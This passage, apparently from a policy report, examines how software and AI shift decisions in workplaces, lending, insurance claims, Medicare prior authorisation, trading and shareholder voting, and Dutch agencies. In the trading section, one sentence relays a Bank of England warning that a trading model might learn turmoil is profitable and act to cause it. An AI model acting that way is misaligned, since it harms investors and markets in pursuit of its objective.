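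The survey asked about 15 uses of software. Four are for instructing workers, such as by allocating schedules and tasks. Seven are for monitoring them, such as by recording their speed, their location or the tone of their emails. The other four are for evaluating them by setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance or maintaining a leaderboard.

In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one of these tools, compared with 76% to 81% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The countries differ even more in how many tools each firm uses. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers reported that their firm used ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often used three to five.

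Outside the United States, the last stages of the chain are much less common than the earlier ones. On average, 69% of the European managers reported tools that instruct workers, 67% tools that monitor them, and only 35% tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% reported tools for sanctioning poor performance, so in most of these firms a person still decides whether to discipline someone. But a manager who sees only a score of 80% for that Friday has little reason to question it.

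These adoption rates use the OECD's very broad definition, which includes software that collects data about workers without processing it. Many of the tools don't use AI. A firm counts as an adopter whether its scheduling program makes suggestions to a supervisor or replaces her, so the rates don't measure how many decisions people have stopped making.

About 60% of the managers surveyed said the tools improved their own decisions, and they credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. The gain in autonomy seems to contradict the idea that software takes decisions away from managers. However, the survey covered mid-level managers, who may have gained some of the freedom that team leaders below them lost.

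Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools also reported at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions. Another 27% said they couldn't follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share thought workers' health was inadequately protected. Almost 90% of managers said their firm had some measure to govern the tools, such as guidelines or audits, but the OECD says it needs more research to establish whether they work. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, calls the existing protections inadequate.

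### Does technology centralise decisions?

The managers who reported more autonomy may well have been right. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) found that some workplace software moves decisions down the hierarchy. It distinguishes tools that make information easier to obtain from tools that make communication easier.

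They illustrate the difference with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country had to decide even matters of war and peace, because he couldn't easily ask his government. Once communication became cheap, the government took over most of those decisions. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, because they have the necessary information.

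A firm can teach workers to solve a problem or have them ask a manager. Suppose a manager has 100 hours a month for questions. Each worker faces ten hard problems a month, solves five and asks about the other five, and each answer takes the manager two hours. Each worker therefore needs ten hours of her time a month, so she can supervise ten people.

If better information lets the workers solve eight problems each, each needs only four hours of the manager's time, and she can supervise 25 people. If communication improves instead, so that each answer takes one hour, the firm may decide to spend less on training because workers can get help more quickly. If they then solve only one problem in ten, each needs nine hours of help, and the manager can supervise 11. Her team is about the same size as it was before either change, but its members decide far less for themselves.

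Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. They combined their own survey of how plants were run with commercial data on the software firms used between 2000 and 2006. They measured how much freedom plant managers had to invest, hire, introduce products and make sales decisions without asking headquarters.

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings a company's data on orders, stock, production and finance into one system, raised a measure of plant managers' autonomy by 0.192. Internal communication networks, or intranets, lowered it by 0.188. A firm that installed both would see almost no net change, so a study that counted both as "computers" could easily find no effect. The estimates are not very precise, with standard errors of 0.085 and 0.096.

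Factory-floor workers had more autonomy in plants with software for computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Intranets seemed to reduce their autonomy, but that result was not statistically significant.

The correlations could mean that firms with independent plant managers buy more ERP software. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP supplier started, since closer firms were more likely to have the software. For intranets, they used differences in telecoms regulation that made networks more expensive in some countries. Both checks strengthened the results. The version published in 2014 reaches the same conclusion about the two kinds of technology.

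AI can leave workers with more or fewer decisions, depending on whether it gives them information or makes communication with headquarters easier. An assistant that helps a mechanic diagnose a fault lets her decide more herself, while a system that sends every warehouse scan to headquarters and returns an instruction leaves the worker with less to decide.

Bloom and colleagues also consider automation, where software solves routine problems. Suppose workers handle the most common 70% of problems and managers handle the rest. If software takes over the most common 40%, workers are left with 30% and managers still handle 30%. Bloom and colleagues could distinguish this from their own explanation because automation would have reduced workers' autonomy, but the design and manufacturing software increased it. The warehouse chain fits the automation case better, though it also takes over some of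 the managers' decisions.

Research on AI has not yet settled which effect is larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave the question of whether AI adoption leads firms to centralise authority for future work. Much of their evidence concerns market concentration. In American retail, for example, single-shop businesses' share of sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. When a chain displaces an independent shop, decisions about stock and opening hours can move from the shop's owner to the chain's headquarters. But one can't tell from market shares alone who makes decisions inside a company, and chains have advantages besides technology.

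An OECD paper summarised in *AI and work* found that monotonous tasks increased less in occupations more exposed to AI between roughly 2011 and 2024, although rising education explained some changes in how people worked better than AI exposure did. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* predicts that real-time collaboration software will decentralise firms and reduce their need for managers. Bloom and colleagues found the opposite for intranets. The difference may be that collaboration software lets workers coordinate directly, so they have less reason to go through a boss.

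### Larger teams and fewer layers

Several large companies have linked AI to cuts in middle management. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) reports that companies including Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey are removing layers, merging departments and using AI agents for routine work. Such announcements are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts. A company that wants to save money may prefer to attribute cuts to AI, and the polling company Gallup reports that Amazon has cited lower costs and simpler oversight as reasons for reducing management roles.

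*AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year. This figure doesn't show how many managers left or why.

Measurements of team size point in the same direction. Gallup found that the average number of people reporting to each American manager, known as the span of control, rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure was nearly 50% higher than in 2013, which implies a 2013 average of about eight. Most of the increase came in the years before 2025, when few firms used AI agents. But the average rose by 1.2 in 2025, compared with about 0.25 a year before that. AI might have contributed to the acceleration, but so might ordinary cost-cutting.

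Team sizes also vary widely around the average. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reports that the median manager still has only five or six direct reports, so a small number of very large teams accounts for the increase. According to HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026), 13% of managers have teams of 25 or more. At an average of 12.1 direct reports each, 100 managers would have 1,210 in total, and the 13 with the largest teams would have at least 325 of them. More than a quarter of the people in Gallup's data are therefore in teams of at least 25.

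Wider spans of control can eliminate many management jobs. A firm with 10,000 front-line workers needs about 2,000 managers across all levels if each supervises six people, and about 900 if each supervises 12.

The best evidence that AI itself plays a part comes from *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025), which used the online résumés of 7 million employees to reconstruct the hierarchies of over 3,100 American public companies. These had ten layers on average. It found that firms flattened their hierarchies after adopting AI. Firms that faced stronger competitive threats also had flatter hierarchies, so some AI adopters may have been under pressure to cut layers anyway. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites a similar finding by Babina and colleagues that firms investing in AI employed proportionally fewer mid-level and senior staff.

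A flatter hierarchy doesn't show whether the departed managers' decisions went to their staff, their superiors or a program. As the example of the manager's 100 hours showed, a large team can consist of people who solve their own problems or people who no longer decide much.

Farach, who works at Microsoft, models how far managers' spans of control could grow. Each worker takes up a fraction *c* of a manager's time, so the manager can supervise at most 1/*c* people. AI shrinks the routine part of *c* but leaves a remainder *f*, because some consequential decisions still need a person. In Farach's newsroom example, AI writes up the minor news, but an editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story.

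Suppose each worker takes a tenth of the manager's time, and a fifth of that time goes to such decisions. Then *c* is 0.1, *f* is 0.02, and the manager can supervise ten people. If AI cuts the routine part to a tenth of its former size, *c* falls to 0.028 and the span rises to about 36. Further cuts to the routine part can't raise the span above 50. If *f* were zero, the same improvement would raise the span to 100, and further improvements could increase it without limit.

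Farach assumes these remainders and doesn't measure them. But the model suggests that a manager with 100 people probably isn't deciding much about any of them, even though their hours, targets and warnings all matter to them.

Spans of control don't necessarily grow steadily either. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a firm's best span can shrink as AI starts to take over workers' tasks and grow only later. A firm that cuts managers as soon as it installs the software could therefore be cutting them too early.

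Junior staff may be among the first to suffer from larger teams. Fortune (2026) argues that coaching and mentoring disappear first when a manager has 12 people instead of six. The remaining managers seem unhappier too. Gallup reports that managers' engagement worldwide fell by nine percentage points after 2022, to 22% in 2025. Middle managers also do much of the coordinating work in companies, and in Bonomi's model, the loss of such work makes voters less able to judge public policy.

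### Who pays and who benefits

A firm that automates these decisions keeps the savings, but others bear some of the losses. If a target is too high and a worker hurts her back, she loses income, her family looks after her, and a health service or insurer may pay for treatment. Unless the firm has to compensate them, it has too little reason to lower the target.

The surveys provide some evidence of strain, though they don't measure injuries. The OECD found that, among workers who said their employer used AI to collect data about them, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform. More than half in each sector worried that the data would lead to decisions biased against them.

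Scheduling can shift costs in a similar way. Suppose software predicts four quiet afternoons in a month and cuts a shop worker's shift by three hours each time. At £12 an hour, she loses £144. She may still have to pay for the childcare she booked, and she can't easily take a second job if her hours keep changing. A supervisor who knew this might have given her work in the stockroom, at the firm's expense.

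Customers bear some of the harm when central planning fails. If one shop manager orders too little, her customers can try another branch, but a bad central forecast can leave every branch short. Such a shortage is far more serious for medicine or baby formula than for cookies.

Customers also gain from consistent decisions. A central system can bring a badly run branch up to the standard of the others, so that branch's customers may benefit most. Walmart's headquarters could see that an item was selling out and restock it without relying on a store manager to notice.

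Workers can gain too, because a program that applies the same rule to everyone's shifts avoids favouritism. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly said the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to report no effect or an increase. In the OECD's separate surveys of manufacturing and finance, four in five workers who use AI said it improved their performance, and three in five said it made their work more enjoyable.

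Customers benefit mainly from the start of the chain, where software forecasts demand and orders stock. Much of the potential harm to workers comes later, when software sets their hours, scores them and punishes them. A firm can get most of the customer benefits without automating the scoring and punishment, and the low adoption of tools that punish workers suggests that many firms already do.

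## Lending, insurance, trading and shareholder voting

In finance, chains of software similar to the warehouse programs in the previous section help determine who gets a mortgage, which medical bills an insurer pays, how fast share prices fall and who sits on company boards. Most of the people affected don't work for the firms involved, whereas the warehouse programs mostly affect a firm's own workers.

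The table shows who could change the outcome before automation and who can change it now in a routine case. A case is routine if no stage flags it as an exception and nobody appeals.

| Chain | Deciders before | Deciders now, in a routine case |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | A banker who often knew the applicant | An underwriter with little room to depart from the software's result |
| Small health claim at Cigna | A medical director, if Cigna thought a refusal worth the cost | Nobody in practice, although a doctor signs the refusals |
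| Large sale of futures | Traders who watched the price as they sold | Whoever gives the program its instructions |
| Shareholder vote | Each shareholder who bothered to vote | A fund manager's voting team, or the outside adviser it follows |

### Mortgages

An American mortgage application goes through several automated stages. Software collects data on the applicant's income, debts and past repayments, and a credit score summarizes the repayment history in one number. Underwriting software then uses the score, the size of the loan and the value of the house to either recommend approval or refer the application to a person.

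Lenders often want to sell the loans they make. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, set detailed rules for the loans they accept and supply underwriting software that applies them. An underwriter at a small bank can still approve someone the software didn't recommend, but the bank may then have to keep the loan and bear the loss if the borrower defaults. Two companies' rules therefore influence decisions at thousands of lenders. Early stages of a lending decision can matter as much as the last one. The EU's highest court has ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

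Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* describes how authority moved from bankers who knew their clients to an underwriting department that judges each file on its contents and the bank's policies. Suppose a bank requires a score of 640, and a caterer scores 630 because she missed two card payments while in hospital. A banker who knows she has bookings for the next year could lend to her anyway, but a fixed cutoff rules her out.

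However, a caterer who has just moved to town has no banker who knows her. Brookings points out that this kind of flexibility often favours existing customers and the well connected. Rules, on the other hand, poorly serve people who don't resemble the bank's earlier successful borrowers, including entrepreneurs with unusual plans and groups that lenders have historically excluded. And if the bank designs its model to maximise profit, the model won't necessarily reproduce a good banker's judgement.

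The evidence on racial discrimination in loan approvals mostly favours automated rules over human judgement. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell et al., 1996) studied applications from 1990, when people still made these decisions by hand, and found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) found a remaining gap of only one to two points in recent national data, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of it. The two studies cover different places and use different methods, so the whole improvement can't be credited to software.

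Bhutta and colleagues also found that the government-backed underwriting systems, which don't consider race, were less likely to recommend approving minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the house. Such systems can remove a loan officer's prejudice while preserving the effects of earlier disadvantage.

Automation has done less to make loan prices fairer. Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than equally risky white borrowers. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at technology-based lenders as at traditional ones. Automated lending has probably made approvals fairer, but the evidence that it has made prices fairer is weak. None of these studies measures what happens to applicants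 like the caterer.

### Small medical claims at Cigna

The Cigna doctors mentioned earlier, who signed refusals in batches, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the system lists tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts each one. If a claim doesn't match the list, software marks it for refusal, and the doctor signs without opening the patient's file.

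The system changed which claims were worth refusing. Traditionally, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it. Processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying many small claims was cheaper than examining them.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was paying every claim for this test without review. It estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. No insurer would spend a few hundred dollars on a doctor's review to save $135, but a PxDx review cost almost nothing, and Cigna added the test.

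Nobody had judged these claims before either, so automation didn't take over a decision from doctors, but patients used to get their money. Counting only the people who decide would not show this change, because the number was roughly zero both before and after.

Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would require hiring many more medical directors and add to the cost of medicine. He also said the system prevents unneeded or even harmful care and had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

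The main check on a wrong denial is an appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. PBS News Hour reported that insurers across the industry issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

One patient who did appeal was Nicholas van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and few people would pursue a $350 bill for that long.

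Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't prevent care, because the review happens after treatment. That distinction is fair, although someone who has just received an unexpected bill may avoid the next test. The Hospitalist reported a class action in which Cigna members claim that the system breaks California's rules on thorough and fair review. The internal documents show how fast doctors worked and that at least some patients received bills they shouldn't have, but not what share of the refusals were wrong.

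UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over more expensive care. The class action, filed in Minnesota in 2023, alleges that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care that doctors considered necessary. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs claim that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. Even if this is correct, the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps staff plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the plaintiffs pursue those based on their insurance contracts, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

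### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the American government's insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities, has usually let doctors perform procedures without asking permission. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required advance approval in six states for some procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that private technology companies handle the requests and that CMS, the agency in charge, invited them to use AI.

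WISeR's rules are stricter than Cigna's practice. A human clinician must review every refusal, while software can help with approvals. On paper, the pilot adds a decision-maker, because a reviewer can now refuse a treatment that a doctor and patient would previously have arranged between themselves.

The reviewer works for a company that receives a percentage of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. The company loses that payment if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores also reduce its pay. The appeal rule discourages wrong refusals only if patients appeal. If a refusal would earn the company $100, and 5% of wrongly refused patients appealed and all of them won, the company could still expect an average of $95 from each wrong refusal and nothing from an approval. The 5% comes from Cigna's estimate for small bills, and Medicare patients in pain may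 well appeal more often.

In May 2026, Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before the pilot began.

The previous arrangement had problems too, since the person recommending a procedure was often the one paid for it. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from the health research group KFF showing that skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, made up 83% of Medicare's spending on the services in the pilot. The average cost per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) quotes the head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, as saying the aim was to give patients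 the care they need, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you".

The pilot started badly. In letters that became public through a lawsuit, CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. The Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. CMS also questioned patterns of refusals by Virtix Health in Washington state. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start-up schedule and said the problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical reviews. In June, CMS ordered Virtix to submit a plan to correct its slow reviews, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

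These delays also burdened patients. CBS News describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road for a single injection because his clinic learned only during his first visit that he needed approval. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had once been finished in about two. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, Fu (2026) quotes doctors there who say the pilot has moved work and costs onto their staff.

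*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) argues that the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that sued to obtain the records. Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

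It is also hard to tell how much the AI contributes to refusals. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that in Texas, companies and federal officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt. The Texas contractor, Cohere Health, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reply that busy clinicians tend to defer to the software, so requiring their signature may not protect patients much.

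The best data on results come from a research letter by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before the launch and in the six months after it. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other services in the pilot fell by 19.5%. Services that didn't need approval showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the drops.

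Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If most of it was wasteful, the pilot has saved public money and spared some patients pointless procedures. But the figures would also fall if patients in pain gave up on getting an injection. There is already good evidence that the pilot delays care, but none on how it affects patients' health. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot, which CMS plans to run until the end of 2031.

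### Trading faster than people can react

Automated trading has a longer record, including two well-documented failures. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced much of the crash to one fund company's sale of 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

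The company used a program that aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. However, high-speed trading programs were buying contracts and reselling them to each other within seconds, which increased the volume without bringing in new buyers. If volume reached 50,000 contracts a minute, the company's program would try to sell 4,500 into the falling market.

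The 2010 sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same company, made partly by hand, took more than five hours. A trader selling by hand would probably have noticed the falling price and stopped. Instead, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The regulators' explanation remains disputed, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market.

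On 1 August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. According to the SEC, a technician had copied new code to seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the last one. The old code on that server kept sending orders because it couldn't register that they had already been filled.

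People were available to intervene. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When employees tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which increased the losses. They had the authority to change the outcome but not enough time to understand what was happening.

Knight's owners bore most of that loss, and ordinary investors have gained from automated trading in normal conditions. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) that it narrowed the gap between the buying and selling prices of large companies' shares, which makes each trade cheaper. Investors gain a little every day, but the harm comes in rare, sudden episodes, so a year without one is little evidence of how large the risk is.

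Financial authorities now worry that AI systems at many firms could react to bad news in the same way. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models or data might take similar positions and all sell in a crisis. It also said that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, had listed correlated behaviour and dependence on a few technology suppliers among the risks of AI. In October 2025, it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks. Neither body was describing a crash that AI had already caused.

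### Who casts the votes in company elections

Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on mergers, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Directors oversee decisions about pollution, workplace safety and the price of medicines, so these votes also affect people who own no shares. In the United States, votes on pay and many shareholder proposals are only advisory, and shareholders' strongest power is to replace the directors.

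An index fund buys shares in every company on a set list. People who save through the fund usually have no vote in those companies, and the fund's manager votes instead. Many managers pay proxy advisers, firms that research the questions on the ballot and recommend how to vote. *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors* (Adams, 2026) estimates that two of these firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, have about 90% of the market.

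The final vote can be automatic. Brian Daly, who leads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, said in a January 2026 speech that many firms use an adviser's recommendations as their default votes (*SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). Firms can override these votes, but he noted that overriding any default takes a lot of effort. He also suspects that some index funds vote by formula because their managers feel obliged to vote.

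Index funds probably silence only a minority of their savers, because most individual investors don't vote the shares they own. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, by Brav, Cain and Zytnick, found that only 12% of individual investors' accounts voted at the average company, casting 32% of the shares that individuals held. Across all shareholders, 80% of shares were voted. If a hundred such investors moved their money into an index fund, about twelve would stop voting, and the fund manager would vote the shares of all hundred.

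The three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold 15–16% of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, according to *Say on Pay* (Illian, 2026). *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) puts their holdings at roughly 20% of the whole American stock market. If only 80% of shares are voted, these holdings amount to between 19% and 25% of the votes. This fits the earlier estimate in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) of about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, which it said could reach 40% within two decades.

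Vanguard, State Street and BlackRock usually support a company's management. In the year to June 2025, Vanguard backed 97.6% of executive pay packages, State Street 96.6% and BlackRock 94.0%. The British manager Legal & General backed only 9%. It voted against the pay of Starbucks' chief executive, who earned $95.8 million, almost 3,000 times a typical barista's salary. Someone choosing between a Vanguard fund and a Legal & General fund may therefore be choosing between opposite votes on pay without knowing it. Illian works for a church investor whose allies campaign against excessive pay, but the voting figures come from the managers' own filings.

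The three were also reluctant to replace directors in 2025. Vanguard supported 8.6% of the candidates nominated by dissident shareholders, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2022) argues that index-fund managers have an incentive to spend too little on oversight and to defer too much to executives. Frequent support for management is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, since a fund manager could study every pay package carefully and conclude that most were reasonable.

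The number of votes makes it difficult to study each one carefully. BlackRock alone voted on 20,495 director elections in 2025, according to *Divergent Mandates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). That is an average of about 80 per working day, although most fall within a few months. Someone has to decide which companies deserve attention, and a general policy settles most of the other votes.

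A change of policy at one adviser can affect hundreds of companies. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026) reports that ISS recommended voting for 61% of environmental proposals in 2024 and 15% in 2025. Average support for these proposals fell from 21% to 15%. ISS may have influenced some investors, but the proposals also changed that year, and many managers were becoming more sceptical on their own.

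JPMorgan's asset-management arm has stopped using proxy advisers when voting its US shares. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* reports that an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, will help manage votes and analyse data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings. According to The Daily Upside, JPMorgan's portfolio managers use this information to guide their votes, so the platform replaces the advisers, while people still formally decide how to vote.

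It isn't clear whether this will make votes more varied. Rourke Reed (2026), in *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers*, expects that it could if each large manager develops its own method. But if managers built their tools on the same few language models and gave them similar instructions, they might end up with a common policy again, and it would be harder to see than a published ISS recommendation. Daly is optimistic about AI agents that could read hundreds of companies' voting documents and recommend votes almost for free, as long as people review the results. The reviewers would still face the difficulty that one person can't think hard about thousands of elections.

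Some proposed reforms would return decisions to other shareholders. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) examines a rule under which index funds would split their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. This would remove the fund managers' influence over the result but give more weight to the remaining voters, including hedge funds and company insiders.

The large asset managers have begun to let investors in their funds choose a voting policy. Lund (2026), in *Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, reports that investors holding $812 billion in BlackRock's funds take part, about 22% of the $3.65 trillion that is eligible. Even these investors mostly choose between ready-made policies, and the 16 that BlackRock offers come from three proxy advisers.

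Vanguard's experience suggests that few ordinary savers will take part in proxy voting programmes. ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025) reports that just over 80,000 investors chose a policy in 2025. According to VISTA Today's *Vanguard Adds Three New Funds, Including Vanguard 500 Index Fund* (2025), an expansion in 2026 would double the number of eligible investors to about 20 million, which implies that about 10 million were eligible before it and that fewer than 1% of them chose a policy.

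A few organisations have great influence over company elections, but this evidence doesn't show that the public is worse off as a result. Nobody knows how more engaged shareholders would have voted, and they might have cared even less about pollution or wages than the index funds do. Influence may also be spreading out again. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) argues that the old voting blocs are breaking up as managers divide their voting teams and rely less on advisers.

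## Government agencies

A borrower refused by one bank can try another, but only one agency can award a housing allowance or cancel a traffic fine. People therefore depend heavily on the official or automated system that decides their case. For most of the twentieth century, an official decided each case after meeting the person or reading their file.

### Officials who made policy case by case

In a 1980 book, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over how to treat them. Lipsky argued that their routines and shortcuts effectively become public policy. For example, if a tax office has enough staff to check only one return in ten, whoever chooses which ones to check is making tax policy, whatever the legislature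 intended.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how much freedom officials had in the Dutch office that awarded student grants. They judged whether each student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, which the ministry regarded as more of a favour than a right. They knew most of their students and sometimes phoned them, or their dean, to ask how they were getting on. If a student's parent was a shopkeeper who kept poor accounts, the officials estimated the family's income themselves.

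They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. On another occasion, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

Students with unusual problems could explain them to someone with the power to help. But if an official disliked a student, or happened to see the student's car from the window, the student had little protection except that a superior had to sign the decision.

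### How the grants office lost its deciders

Bovens and Zouridis divide the change in such agencies into three stages, all of which the grants office went through. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they use a program that does much of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases, and an official looks at one only if the citizen complains or objects.

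| Period | What the computer did | What officials could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1960s | Nothing | Decide who got a grant and how much |
| Early 1980s | Proposed a decision | Accept or reject it |
| From 1986 | Made the decision and printed it | Type in forms, and reconsider a case if the student objected |
| From about 1996 | Increasingly took data straight from students and other agencies | Maintain the system, answer questions and handle objections |

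The first computers only stored information and printed decisions. But a program that prints decisions needs a fixed list of possible decisions, which requires a standard way to assess applicants and the same facts about each one. Automating one step therefore forced the office to standardise the steps before it, which made those steps easy to automate too. The need for standard data had an effect similar to the one in the model by Demirer and colleagues described earlier, in which firms automate neighbouring steps to save on checking.

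The Student Finance Act of 1986 completed the change by specifying the assessment in such detail that officials had almost nothing left to judge.

Until 1990, up to three people in turn could let a speeding driver off in the Netherlands. The police officer could give a warning. If the driver didn't pay the fine, a public prosecutor could reduce it or drop the case, and if the prosecutor went to court, a judge made the final decision. In 1990, the country moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system to handle them. By the time Bovens and Zouridis were writing, a camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and computers at a central collection agency, the CJIB, issued the fine. Nobody with the power to cancel the fine saw the case unless the driver appealed.

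Appeals had also become less useful. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing might once have persuaded the prosecutor to lower the fine, but under the new law even a sympathetic human reviewer couldn't do this. In the early years, the CJIB left its phone number off the notices because it didn't want drivers to contact it.

Bovens and Zouridis report that hundreds of case managers disappeared, though they don't give staff numbers for either agency. System designers took over the managers' central role, along with the discretion involved in turning a law into code. When the designers of the student grant system coded the rules on travel expenses, an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

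Still, the software ended the old abuses. Bovens and Zouridis note that an expert system will not look out of the window to check whether an applicant came by car. They also cite Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions in comparable agencies rose strongly when software fully supported the decision-making. Most errors occurred where the software supported only part of a decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level agency may be the worst of the three types for the rule of law, even though an official is still involved in every case.

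### From single agencies to chains

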